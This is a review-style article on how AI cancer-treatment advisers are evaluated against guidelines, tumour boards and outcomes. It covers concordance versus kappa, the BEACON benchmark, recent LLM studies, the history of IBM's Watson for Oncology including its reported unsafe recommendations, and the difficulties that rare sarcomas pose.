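# Where AI Advice on Cancer Treatment Fails: Rare Disease, Conflicting Evidence, End-of-Life Choices and Scarce Resources

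## How cancer treatment is chosen and how AI advice is judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that advise on cancer treatment take in a description of a patient and return a recommendation, such as surgery, chemotherapy or observation. They are a form of clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians about particular patients. Most of the systems under test in 2026 are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and answer in text. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) reviewed 29 publications on the subject and reported that AI advice matched that of specialists 62% to 76% of the time. Agreement was highest where clear guidelines settle the choice, and lower for rare tumours, for frail or elderly patients, and where several treatments were defensible.

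When the software's advice differs from the specialists', the software may be wrong, the specialists may be wrong, or the study may have defined the right answer badly. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how doctors choose a treatment.

### One patient, from scan to treatment

A hypothetical 66-year-old woman has jaundice. A CT scan shows a mass of almost four centimetres in the head of her pancreas, and a biopsy confirms adenocarcinoma, the most common type of pancreatic cancer. Her doctors then stage the disease by recording the extent of the tumour (T), whether it has spread to nearby lymph nodes (N) and any metastases in distant organs (M). They also judge whether a surgeon could remove the tumour completely. The tumour presses on a large vein and touches less than half the circumference of the artery that supplies the bowel. She also has a four-millimetre spot in one lung, which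 is probably harmless.

The doctors now turn to a guideline, a published set of treatment recommendations from a professional body. Studies of AI advice often refer to those of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) in the United States and the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO). *AI-assisted tumor board decision-making in pancreatic oncology* (Mergen, Busch and colleagues, 2026) summarises the NCCN criteria. A tumour is resectable if it touches no artery and a surgeon could rebuild any vein it involves. The woman's tumour touches an artery, which makes it borderline, and the usual plan is neoadjuvant chemotherapy, given before surgery to shrink the tumour and improve the chance of removing all of it. If the cancer had clearly spread to other organs, treatment would normally be palliative, meaning that it aims to prolong life or ease symptoms rather than to cure.

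Guideline panels grade their recommendations because the studies behind them vary in quality. An NCCN category 1 recommendation is based on high-level evidence. Category 2A means the evidence is weaker but the panel agrees the treatment is appropriate. European guidelines often pair a number for the type of study with a letter for the strength of the advice. In the scheme in *Sentinel lymph node mapping in endometrial cancer*, level 2 covers small or possibly biased randomised trials, level 4 covers studies that look back through patient records, and grade C marks a treatment as optional.

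*Levels of Evidence for Radiation Therapy Recommendations* reports that only 9.7% of the NCCN's radiotherapy recommendations in 2020 were category 1, while 81% were category 2A. For drugs, *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories* reports that only about half of the recommended uses had a trial against an appropriate comparator in at least one patient group. So a model that follows the guideline perfectly often reproduces what a panel of experts agreed on without strong trials.

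The woman's case then goes to a tumour board, also called a multidisciplinary team, where cancer specialists meet to agree a treatment recommendation for each patient. At the Munich hospital where Mergen and colleagues work, the board brings together surgeons, medical oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and gastroenterologists. *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons' Initial Recommendations to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board* covers 216 patients at one hospital, where the board added to the surgeon's plan in 38.4% of cases and replaced it entirely in 25%. The board rarely changed the overall aim of treatment, switching between curative and palliative treatment in only five patients.

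The board recommends a treatment, and the patient decides whether to have it. If she accepts chemotherapy and later has her operation, the board will usually discuss her case again to decide whether to recommend more treatment.

### Where an AI adviser enters

Some tools do not recommend treatment. Lorenzo, Montaña-Méndez and colleagues (2026), for example, built one that fills in the forms for a lung tumour board from the patient's records. Other tools analyse cases alongside the board. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* reports a small trial of locally run models in which one model flagged a secondary finding on a scan that nobody had yet followed up, and the board amended its recommendation.

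The software can also advise on treatment directly, with or without a board. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026), in *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, tested several such arrangements on 728 patients in Ukraine. When the board and software worked together and disagreed, the case went back to the board. Over six months, doctors changed the treatment plan for 25.1% of patients assessed by a board alone, 22.8% of those assessed by the software alone, and 15.5% of those assessed by both. All the patients were under 61 and newly diagnosed, with no other serious illness. The rate of changes measures how stable the plans were, and a stable plan is not necessarily a good one.

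An LLM learns about oncology from training text that stops at some date. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the software gives the model documents to read when it answers. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) loaded the relevant guidelines into a version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 and switched off web access. Even with retrieval, the same question can produce different advice, because an LLM normally draws each word from a range of likely ones. Across three runs on different days, the model gave fully consistent answers in 61 of 90 combinations of patient and guideline.

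### Three reference standards

To score such advice, researchers need a reference standard, meaning whatever the study counts as the right answer. They have three candidates.

The guideline is public, fixed and the same for everyone, but it was written for typical patients, so someone has to interpret it for each case. In the study by Krollmann and colleagues, one experienced surgical oncologist did this for 30 patients who had undergone surgery for pancreatic, gastric or colorectal cancer. The model fully agreed with the oncologist's interpretation in 21 cases, and the hospital's own tumour board also did so in 21, though not all the same ones. The model followed the guideline in 17 of the 21 cases where the board had followed it, but in only 4 of the 9 where the board had departed from it, so the two tended to depart from it for the same patients.

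Some of that trouble probably comes from the reference used to judge the advice. Six of the 14 serious deviations in individual runs concerned patients for whom the guideline allows either chemotherapy or surveillance. Scoring against a single right answer may have counted a permissible choice as an error.

The tumour board's decision is the second possible standard for judging AI advice. The board considers factors that no guideline covers, such as a patient's frailty or the surgeon's opinion of the scan. But it usually records only one recommendation, without the runner-up, and it may be mistaken, so a high score shows only that the AI's advice resembles local practice. Watson for Oncology, IBM's early system for advising on cancer treatment, faced this criticism in hospitals outside the United States.

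The remaining standard is what happened to the patient. Treatment is meant to extend survival, and some researchers have judged advice by it, for instance with a Korean registry of liver cancer patients. But each patient receives one treatment, so nobody sees how the alternative would have gone. Doctors also tend to give harsher treatments to fitter people, who would have lived longer anyway. Survival time also doesn't measure how patients felt while they were alive.

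### Concordance, kappa and a second board

Concordance, the share of cases in which the AI's advice matches the reference, is simple to understand but easily inflated. Suppose board A and a model each choose between chemotherapy and observation for the same 100 patients, who have had surgery for colon cancer. Board A recommends chemotherapy for 80 of them and the model for 90. They agree on chemotherapy for 75 patients and on observation for 5, so concordance is 80%.

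Much of this would have happened anyway. If both handed out recommendations at random in those same proportions, they would coincide on chemotherapy in 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of cases and on observation in 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%, which makes 74%. Kappa, the measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced, removes this chance agreement. With Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected by chance, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula as

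κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here that is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. A second board, B, judges the same 100 patients and recommends chemotherapy for 78.

| Pair | Both choose chemotherapy | Both choose observation | Disagree | Concordance | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board A and model | 75 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 74% | 0.23 |
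| Board A and board B | 70 | 12 | 18 | 82% | 67% | 0.46 |

The model's concordance with board A is almost as high as board B's. Its kappa is much lower, at 0.23 compared with 0.46, because the model identified only 5 of the 20 patients whom board A would have spared chemotherapy, while board B identified 12. These kappa values are usually labelled "fair" and "moderate", although *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which uses those labels, acknowledges that they are arbitrary.

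*Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* shows the gap between the two measures in a test on 242 gynaecological cancer cases. Two raters gave the model's recommendations average scores just under 90%, against 93% to 94% for the board's. Agreement between model and board (kappa) was only 0.26 for one rater and 0.33 for the other. Both results can be true because two different plans for the same patient can each look sensible.

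Disagreement like that between boards A and B occurs in practice. In *Multicentre study of multidisciplinary team assessment of pancreatic cancer resectability* (2019), seven boards in Northern Europe received the same scans and notes for 19 patients. All seven agreed on whether to aim for cure for only nine patients. For seven patients, one board considered the tumour resectable and another considered it unresectable. In *Intra-observer agreements in multidisciplinary team assessments of pancreatic cancer patients*, Kirkegård, Al-Saiddi and colleagues (2021) presented 18 of the patients to six of the boards again about two years later. The boards chose the same treatment as before only 46% of the time. Their key members had not changed, but several boards had moved towards chemotherapy before surgery. A board decision from two years ago can therefore be an out-of-date reference, even for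 the board that made it.

Some of the divergence begins with staging, before anyone discusses treatment. In *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations*, Hoeijmakers, Heineman and colleagues (2020) had eleven Dutch boards assess ten lung cancer patients, chosen because their cases were difficult. Agreement between the boards, measured by kappa, was about 0.54 for the overall stage and 0.43 for treatment. A model that receives the stage in its prompt skips staging, a step on which these boards already disagreed.

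### BEACON

A French study, BEACON, includes this human disagreement in its measurements. The Paris public hospital group, Assistance Publique – Hôpitaux de Paris, sponsors the study, which is registered on ClinicalTrials.gov as NCT07739121. The October 2026 version of the registry entry, which appears in Tundra Space's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*, describes 100 synthetic cases, 20 for each of five groups of cancers: breast, lung, urological, digestive and gynaecological. Two independent boards per group judge every case. Six LLMs, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each receive the same text five times, without retrieval or web access. The study is due to finish in March 2027.

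The protocol splits each recommendation into five parts: the aim of treatment, surgery, radiotherapy, drug treatment, and further tests. For each part, two recommendations score 2 if they contain the same options, 1 if they share at least one, and 0 if they share none. A computer calculates this for every pairing of a model with a board, and for the two boards with each other. A model averaging 1.4 against the boards would be close to the human level if the boards averaged 1.5 against each other, but well below it if they averaged 1.9. Where the boards choose different options, the protocol labels that part of the case "equipoise", and a panel reviews it without knowing who gave which answer. A separate endpoint counts recommendations that could cause serious harm, because a model could make a few of these and still have a good average score.

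The rule has a soft spot. An adviser that lists many options will seldom score 0, so vagueness may pay.

The choice of cases is the larger worry. In an earlier version of the entry, on TrialX's page of the same title, the researchers planned to use kappa to measure agreement with the two boards' consensus, together with a guideline table locked in advance. They also excluded any question "not resolvable by current guidelines". The revised scoring suits open questions better. But if the exclusion still applies, BEACON will provide little evidence about patients whose treatment the guidelines don't settle.

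### How the endpoint sets the score

Two 2026 studies of pancreatic cancer show how much the results depend on the question being studied. In *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.2 structured summaries of 125 patients from a hospital in Leshan, China. The model chose the same broad management category as the multidisciplinary board for 119 of them (95.2%).

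The comparison used five treatment categories and ignored the choice of drugs, the dose and the order of treatments. For many patients, the stage of the cancer almost determines the category. The model had no mismatches among the 22 patients with metastatic disease. All six mismatches were in patients whose tumours were resectable or locally advanced, where comorbidities and surgical risk matter more. Liu and colleagues did not test a simple decision tree on the same patients, so it is unknown whether one would have done as well. They treat the 95.2% agreement rate as an upper bound. The selection of patients probably also raised the rate. Of the 269 cases the board had discussed, the study kept the 125 with complete records, and all of those patients were fully active or nearly so.

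Mergen and colleagues used fewer categories and got a much worse result. They gave Llama 3.3, an open-weight model already old by the time of publication, the reports on 42 newly diagnosed patients and asked it to choose between immediate surgery, neoadjuvant chemotherapy and palliative treatment. The board had chosen surgery for 12, neoadjuvant chemotherapy for 7 and palliative treatment for 23. The team tried four ways of writing the prompt:

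| Prompt | Accuracy | Neoadjuvant patients found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 66.7% | 1 of 7 |
| Question with the categories defined | 78.6% | 0 of 7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of seven answers | 78.6% | 0 of 7 |
| Question with worked examples | 56.7% | 3 of 3 |

The two prompts with the highest accuracy missed all seven patients due for chemotherapy before surgery (neoadjuvant treatment). Overall accuracy barely reflects this failure, because a model that never chose neoadjuvant treatment but got everyone else right would still score 35 out of 42, or 83%. Kappa does not reveal it either, since the published counts for the second prompt give a value of about 0.60, at the top of the "moderate" band. The failure shows up only in a count for each category. When the prompt included worked examples, the model instead wrongly sent 12 of the other 27 patients to neoadjuvant treatment.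 All these rates are imprecise because there were so few cases, and detecting 0 of 7 patients is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 41%.

One of the seven was much like the invented woman above, with a 3.9-centimetre tumour in the head of the pancreas, limited contact with an artery and a tiny, probably benign lung nodule. The board wanted chemotherapy first. The model recommended immediate surgery, citing the limited contact with the artery. More often it made the opposite error, treating heavy involvement of blood vessels as a reason not to attempt a cure.

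The two studies differed in their hospitals, patients, categories and form of input, as well as in the model tested. They therefore don't show that ChatGPT-5.2 is good at this task and Llama 3.3 is bad, though the newer model may well be better.

### Four sources of divergence

A mismatch can have at least four sources, and they call for different remedies.

Evidence may be missing from the patient's file, or it may not exist because nobody has done the test or the trial. In the study by Krollmann and colleagues, 21 of the 30 case summaries contained nothing about other illnesses, which a board may well know about. *Oncotype DX results increase concordance in adjuvant chemotherapy recommendations* reports that agreement between oncologists rose from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.85 when the result of a gene test on breast tumours filled such a gap.

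Evidence may also conflict, and more of it does not necessarily help. Kirkegård and colleagues cite the first results of PREOPANC, a Dutch trial of chemoradiotherapy before pancreatic surgery. The trial showed no survival benefit across all 248 patients, but median survival rose from 13 to 17 months in those with borderline tumours. One board could reasonably act on the whole trial and another on the subgroup. Including the full paper in a model's prompt would not settle which result to follow.

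People who agree on the evidence can still want different things. The invented woman might refuse to go through months of chemotherapy for the chance of an operation, or she might accept almost anything for it. Benchmarks tend to leave out what the patient wants. The case format in BEACON's earlier entry, for example, has fields for stage, biomarkers, fitness and comorbidities, but none for the patient's preferences. Roohani, Handtke and colleagues (2025), in *The sarcoma ring trial*, told 21 specialist centres to assume that each patient wanted maximum therapy. Even then, only a third of the centres supported the most popular plan for the median case, so differing values cannot explain all the disagreement between boards.

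Hospitals also differ in the drugs, machines and trials they can offer. The Munich board chose curative treatment for a few patients with limited metastases because a study was open to them. A model given only the guideline would have classed their treatment as palliative. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan used American NCCN guidelines for hospitals in Ukraine, and they list adaptation to local conditions as future work. Without that adaptation, such a system can recommend a treatment that follows the guideline but that the hospital cannot provide.

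## Watson for Oncology in hospitals outside the United States

Watson for Oncology, which IBM began selling around 2014, had this problem of local fit in several countries. By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use the system, but only two American hospitals had adopted it. Those counts come from an investigation by the medical news site STAT, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

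### Training in New York

IBM built Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York. Watson's recommendations came from what a couple of dozen of the hospital's doctors had taught it about particular kinds of patient. It searched the medical literature only for articles to accompany those recommendations. McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) describe the training for breast cancer in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*. The New York doctors scored Watson's suggestions on more than 550 test cases, and their scores went back into the system. According to STAT's reporters, the training did not use patients' outcomes. Some users nevertheless believed that Watson drew on treatment results from around the world.

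Hospital staff entered a patient's details, often by hand, and Watson returned a list of treatments labelled by colour. Green meant "recommended", the approach Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred, orange meant "for consideration", an alternative supported by evidence, and red meant "not recommended".

The reporters watched three oncologists and five IBM engineers teach the system about bladder cancer. The group had trouble deciding how to label treatments for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the other option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," said Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, but they had to choose a colour anyway. A green label could therefore be based on a large randomised trial or on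 the opinion of three oncologists.

Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that vast experience is the next best thing to a trial, and that doctors who rarely see a given cancer should be able to draw on it. That argument applies well to hospitals with no cancer specialists, but less well to hospitals whose own specialists treat different patients with different drugs than the trainers do.

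### The Bengaluru study

The best-known test was at the Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Centre in Bengaluru, India, which was already using the system. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2018), Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues examined 638 breast cancer cases for which the hospital's tumour board had chosen treatment between 2014 and 2016. They ran the same cases through Watson in 2016 and counted a match if the board's treatment was on Watson's green or orange list.

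By that count, Watson agreed with 73% of the board's original decisions. To allow for drugs and guidelines that had appeared since those decisions, the researchers sent the disagreements back to the board, which judged them again without seeing Watson's answers. After this second review, agreement was 90% in the version presented at a conference in December 2016 and 93% in the published paper.

The conference figures for subgroups were much lower than 90%. MDedge's *It's elementary* gives agreement of 79% for the 514 patients whose cancer had not spread and 46% for the 124 whose cancer had. These average 73%, so they belong to the first comparison, although The ASCO Post's *SABCS 2016* prints similar figures directly under the 90%. Agreement was 68% for triple-negative tumours, which lack the three receptors that the main targeted and hormonal drugs act on, and 35% for metastatic tumours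 that lack one of those receptors, HER2. Somashekhar attributed the higher agreement on triple-negative disease to its having fewer treatments to disagree about. Agreement was also lower in most older age groups than in patients under 45. Frailty and other illnesses might explain this, but the study did not test it.

The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only cases where the board had disagreed with Watson. At 73% agreement, there were about 172 such cases. To reach 93%, the board must have switched to one of Watson's options in about 127 of them. Some of those switches no doubt reflected new drugs, but random changes of mind would also have raised the rate. The review left out the 466 or so cases where the board had agreed with Watson. If the board had moved away from Watson in one in ten of those, the final rate would have been about 86%, and at one in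 five it would have been 78%. Both rates of change are plausible, because the pancreatic cancer boards that Kirkegård and colleagues retested repeated fewer than half of their earlier choices.

The health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera raised this objection soon after publication. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, concluded that 73% was the only usable figure, but when he counted only the green list, Watson and the board agreed on 46% of cases. Including the orange list means comparing one treatment with several instead of with one, and the paper did not say how long that list was. He also noted that the study left out four uncommon types of breast tumour because Watson had not been trained on them.

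In *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, IBM's deputy chief health officer interpreted the same numbers differently, taking the rise in agreement from 73% to 90% as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science. For metastatic disease, the post stated that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that doctors had often overridden a sound recommendation because of a patient's circumstances. That may well be true of some patients. But IBM was treating agreement as evidence for Watson without treating disagreement as evidence against it, so no result could have counted against the system.

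According to the conference reports, the study had no external funding, but four of the paper's eleven authors list a current or former post at IBM. STAT found in 2017 that all but one of the studies of Watson for Oncology had come from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both. Such ties are a reason to examine closely the choices behind the counts, though they don't make the counts wrong. In Bengaluru, the orange list, the one-sided review and probably the excluded tumours all raised the score.

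### Bangkok and Incheon

In 2017 IBM published results from two more customers. IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* gives overall agreement of 83% at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. At Gachon University Gil Medical Center in Incheon, South Korea, agreement was 73% for high-risk colon cancer and 49% for certain gastric cancers. IBM attributed the 49% figure to regional differences in guidelines and drug availability.

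Two papers from Incheon report agreement with Watson for the green list alone and for the green and orange lists together. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) covers 65 patients with advanced gastric cancer, and *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) covers 69 patients. McNamara and colleagues report agreement in the same two ways for three breast cancer specialists in New Jersey.

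| Study | Cancer | Green only | Green or orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru, first comparison (Coiera) | Breast | 46% | 73% |
| Incheon (Choi and colleagues) | Gastric | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Incheon (Kim and colleagues) | Colorectal | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| New Jersey (McNamara and colleagues) | Breast | 78.5% | 87.9% |

On the generous count, agreement with Watson was about the same in Incheon and New Jersey. On the strict count, the American specialists agreed with Watson's first choice far more often than the Asian boards did. Distance from New York probably explains part of this gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because the cancers and patients also differed. One of the three New Jersey specialists had once worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering. She chose a green option in 84% of cases, compared with 75% for her colleagues, though with so few doctors this difference could be chance.

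The colorectal study also shows that Watson and a hospital's board can follow the same guideline and still disagree. The Incheon board's choices complied with the American NCCN guideline in 97.1% of cases and Watson's green options in 88.4%, but the two matched in only 46.4%. The guideline often lists several regimens, and Watson and the board ranked them differently.

### One drug in Korea

The clearest example is S-1, a drug that combines tegafur, which the body turns into the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil, with two compounds that make it more effective and easier to tolerate. Korean doctors use it routinely for gastric cancer and American doctors do not. Choi and colleagues list 38 patients for whom the board did not choose Watson's green option. Nineteen of them had had their tumour removed, and the board wanted to give them S-1 alone to reduce the risk of recurrence. For 13 of those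 19, Watson recommended chemotherapy combined with radiation, which was the usual American treatment. For the other six, it recommended two other chemotherapy drugs, capecitabine and oxaliplatin.

S-1 alone accounts for half of the disagreements. Choi and colleagues describe the drug as missing from Watson, but their counts suggest that it was included. Only 8 of the board's 65 choices fell outside both the green and the orange lists, so at least 11 of the 19 patients must have had S-1 among their orange options, unless the team matched regimens loosely. Watson apparently ranked S-1 below the treatment preferred in New York. The study did not follow survival, so it does not show which ranking was better for these patients.

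Insurance explains some of the rest. Watson recommended combinations for HER2-positive metastatic gastric cancer that Korea's national insurer did not cover, and three patients turned down a biological drug because they would have had to pay for it. Kim and colleagues report that some patients with stage IV rectal cancer received older chemotherapy because the insurer would not pay for regorafenib, which both Watson and the board had recommended. At a 2017 conference, Korean researchers reported that the insurer also did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer.

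Local guidelines also led doctors elsewhere to disagree with Watson. Oncologists in Bangkok followed Japanese guidelines for gastric cancer. Doctors at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases and dropped the project. Leif Jensen, who directed the centre that included the oncology department, complained that the system gave too much weight to American studies and too little to international ones.

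Doctors at Guy's Cancer Centre in London tried to measure how much of the gap adaptation could close. *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system* compares Watson's recommendations with a panel's decisions on 213 patients with early breast cancer. Watson matched the specific type of treatment in 70% of cases. The panel then reviewed the disagreements, identified four differences between British and American practice, and counted the affected cases as matches, which raised agreement to 89%. The largest difference was the use of carboplatin before surgery for triple-negative tumours. The four differences could account for most of the gap, but the review had the same one-way design as the one in Bengaluru, and nobody retrained Watson to test whether it would behave as the reclassified figures assumed.

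IBM responded that hospitals could customise the system. Some did, but adapting Watson to a specialist hospital made it agree with the doctors there more often and gave them less new advice. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme in Bangkok, told STAT that his doctors saw little use in hearing their own guidance repeated.

### Agreement as evidence

Concordance between Watson and a tumor board is weak evidence of benefit. A concordance study counts a disagreement as a failure even when Watson has the better treatment, which is the one situation in which the software could improve a specialist's decision. It also counts agreement as a success when both choose the same inferior treatment. Coiera argued that researchers needed to find out how often the advice changed doctors' minds, and whether the patients then did better.

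The nearest thing to a test of quality came from Bangkok. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, paired Watson's green options with the treatments that the hospital's doctors had given. In 166 of 313 pairs the two were identical. A panel of the hospital's oncologists judged the other 147 pairs without knowing which treatment came from Watson:

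| Panel's verdict on the 147 differing pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both acceptable | 53 |
| Only Watson's option acceptable | 19 |
| Only the doctors' treatment acceptable | 47 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

The panel accepted Watson's option in 72 of the 147 pairs. A simple concordance study would have scored all 147 as errors. The panel rejected Watson's option in 24% of all pairs and the doctors' treatment in 15%. In one case, it rejected both treatments for a rectal cancer because practice had changed by the time the panel met.

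This design was better than Bengaluru's, but it had limits. A treatment counted as "acceptable" if it followed the hospital's own practices, a standard that favoured its doctors. But the researchers included only cases where Thai patients could get the drugs Watson recommended, which removed one of the main causes of disagreement abroad. IBM Watson Health funded the work. Suwanvecho and colleagues call such blinded comparisons a first step and ask for studies of long-term health outcomes.

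There is some evidence that Watson changed decisions. In New Jersey, McNamara and colleagues showed its advice to oncologists who did not specialise in breast cancer. After they saw it, the share of cases in which they chose an option Watson rated green or orange rose from 75.5% to 95.3%. Breast specialists' choices hardly changed. McNamara and colleagues, several of whom worked for IBM, treat the change among the non-specialists as an improvement. But it was an improvement only where Watson was right, and the study judged choices by Watson's own ratings.

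A hospital in the Mongolian capital had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson nearly 100% of the time, according to Chen, whose company was the hospital's majority owner. He thought this was the best use of the system because the patients would otherwise have seen generalists with little cancer training. He may have been right, but the agreement rate doesn't measure the quality of the advice, since nobody at the hospital could challenge it. STAT reported in 2017 that IBM had published no scientific paper on how Watson affected patients.

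Doctors who wanted to challenge a recommendation had little information about how Watson had reached it. Kim and colleagues note that the scoring method Watson used to rank treatments was confidential. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in Busan, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but displayed a supporting study of patients whose cancer had. Kang could not find out why. Watson's training process suggests that the New York doctors' preferences produced the recommendation and a separate search supplied the article. A user who saw only the article would naturally assume that Watson had weighed that trial against others.

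IBM and the doctors who worked with it made a more modest case for the system. In a 2017 post, IBM compared Watson to a colleague whose second opinion may confirm a plan or prompt a rethink, and stressed that doctors still make the decision. Somashekhar told STAT that for every case his board discussed, there were five it had no time for. Watson took a median of 40 seconds to analyse a case, against about 20 minutes for people. These advantages matter if the advice is sound, but the concordance studies did not settle whether it was.

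### Unsafe advice and the end of the product

In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to Gizmodo Australia, the documents came from two presentations that Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, gave in June and July 2017. Norden also co-authored the Bengaluru paper. Around the time of those presentations, IBM wrote in a public post on Bangkok and Incheon, signed with Norden's job title, that Watson agreed with expert physicians "in the vast majority of cases".

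In one example, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, Watson recommended a drug that can cause severe or fatal haemorrhage, according to Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018). *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) adds that no patients were harmed. According to the documents described in Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, Watson made such recommendations because its trainers had used a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data and relied on the views of a few specialists.

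An error rate can't be calculated from a list of bad examples, and by then Watson had helped in the care of more than 84,000 patients. But the failure was not isolated. The Bangkok panel later rejected one of Watson's lung cancer options partly because it included bevacizumab, which carries a risk of bleeding. This kind of error also differs from the disagreement over S-1, although a concordance score counts each as one mismatch. A Korean board and a New York hospital can each defend their choice for a patient after stomach surgery, but no country's guidelines would support giving a drug that can cause haemorrhage to a man who is already bleeding heavily.

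IBM discontinued Watson for Oncology in 2021, and its health division later passed to Merative, according to Khanbhai, Patkar and colleagues in *Breast Cancer Decision Support* (2024). They reused the London patients' cases to compare Watson with Deontics, a rival program that applies written guidelines as explicit rules. Among 165 patients whose cases seemed simple enough not to need the board's review, Deontics matched the expert panel in 98.8% of cases and Watson in 78.8%. Patkar is the chief medical officer of the company that makes Deontics.

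The comparison was also uneven because Watson's answers dated from 2020, while the panel had updated its decisions in 2023 and Deontics had that year's guidelines. The panel decisions against which Watson was judged appear to have changed since the earlier London study. In that study, after the allowance for British practice, Watson disagreed with the panel's treatment plan in 16 of 213 cases. It now disagreed in 35 of 165, although these were supposed to be the easier patients from the same group and Watson's answers had not changed.

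## Sarcoma and other rare cancers

The Bengaluru study left out uncommon tumours that Watson had not been trained on. A large language model will recommend a treatment for any tumour a doctor describes, however rare. Specialists find that advice difficult to judge because they often have little evidence themselves.

### Why rare cancers are hard for any adviser

The European Society for Medical Oncology counts a cancer as rare if fewer than six people in 100,000 develop it each year. Together, these cancers make up 25% to 30% of cancer diagnoses in the United States and Europe, according to *RareCure*, a 2026 paper on software that searches for treatments for rare tumours.

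Soft tissue sarcomas are cancers of tissues such as fat, muscle and nerves. About 13,000 Americans develop one each year, but there are more than 50 subtypes, so each has fewer than 260 new American patients a year on average. A randomised trial needs nearly 800 patients to have a good chance of detecting a rise in survival from 50% to 60%. If one in ten American patients with an average subtype joined such a trial, recruitment would take about 30 years. Fewer than 5% of the subtypes have trials of their own.

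Doctors treating rare cancers have to rely on weaker evidence. Single-arm trials have no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether a tumour that stopped growing would have stopped without the treatment. Other trials pool several subtypes, which can hide a drug's benefit if it works in only one of them. Much of the remaining literature consists of case reports, which doctors tend to write about patients who did surprisingly well or were unusual in some way. Guideline panels fill the gaps with expert opinion, but experts disagree, as the 21 specialist centres did in the sarcoma ring trial by Roohani and colleagues.

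### What rarity does to a language model

An LLM learns from its training text which words tend to follow which. Little of that text is about any one rare subtype, and some of what there is describes unusual patients. The review by Liu and colleagues lists the over-representation of common cases in training data as a recurring cause of error.

When a doctor describes a rare sarcoma to an AI model, most of the description (a deep mass in the thigh, high grade, no metastases) would fit a more common sarcoma equally well. Perhaps one or two words identify the subtype. Unless those words have strong associations in the model, it will most likely give the treatment for the more common disease, in an answer that reads as fluently as a correct one.

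Retrieval can supply only what someone has written. A search on a common cancer may return a guideline paragraph that settles the choice of treatment, but a search on a rare one may return a general chapter on sarcoma, a trial that mixed ten subtypes and a report on two patients. The model then has to weigh these sources against each other, and specialists disagree about how to do that.

This account is plausible but unproven. None of the studies below examined a model's training text, and a generic answer could also result from a poor summary of the case.

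### Three tests on sarcoma

In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o as a decision support tool in multidisciplinary sarcoma tumor boards*, Ammo, Guillaume and colleagues (2025) invented five patients and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to act as a sarcoma board. Five specialists at a hospital in Aachen, Germany, rated its answers from 1 to 5. The paper reports a mean of 3.76, although its scores for the five rating criteria average 3.87. The two surgeons gave 4.48 on average, the radiologist and pathologist 3.86, and the radiation oncologist 2.68. Because each field had only one or two raters, the lowest score could mean either that the radiation oncologist was strict or that the model is weak on radiotherapy.

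Some of the errors are consistent with a bias towards surgery, the usual treatment for a solid tumour. For one liposarcoma, a cancer of fat tissue, the model left out the chemotherapy and radiotherapy that the German guideline recommends before surgery. For a desmoid tumour, which invades nearby tissue but does not spread, it gave too little weight to watching and waiting.

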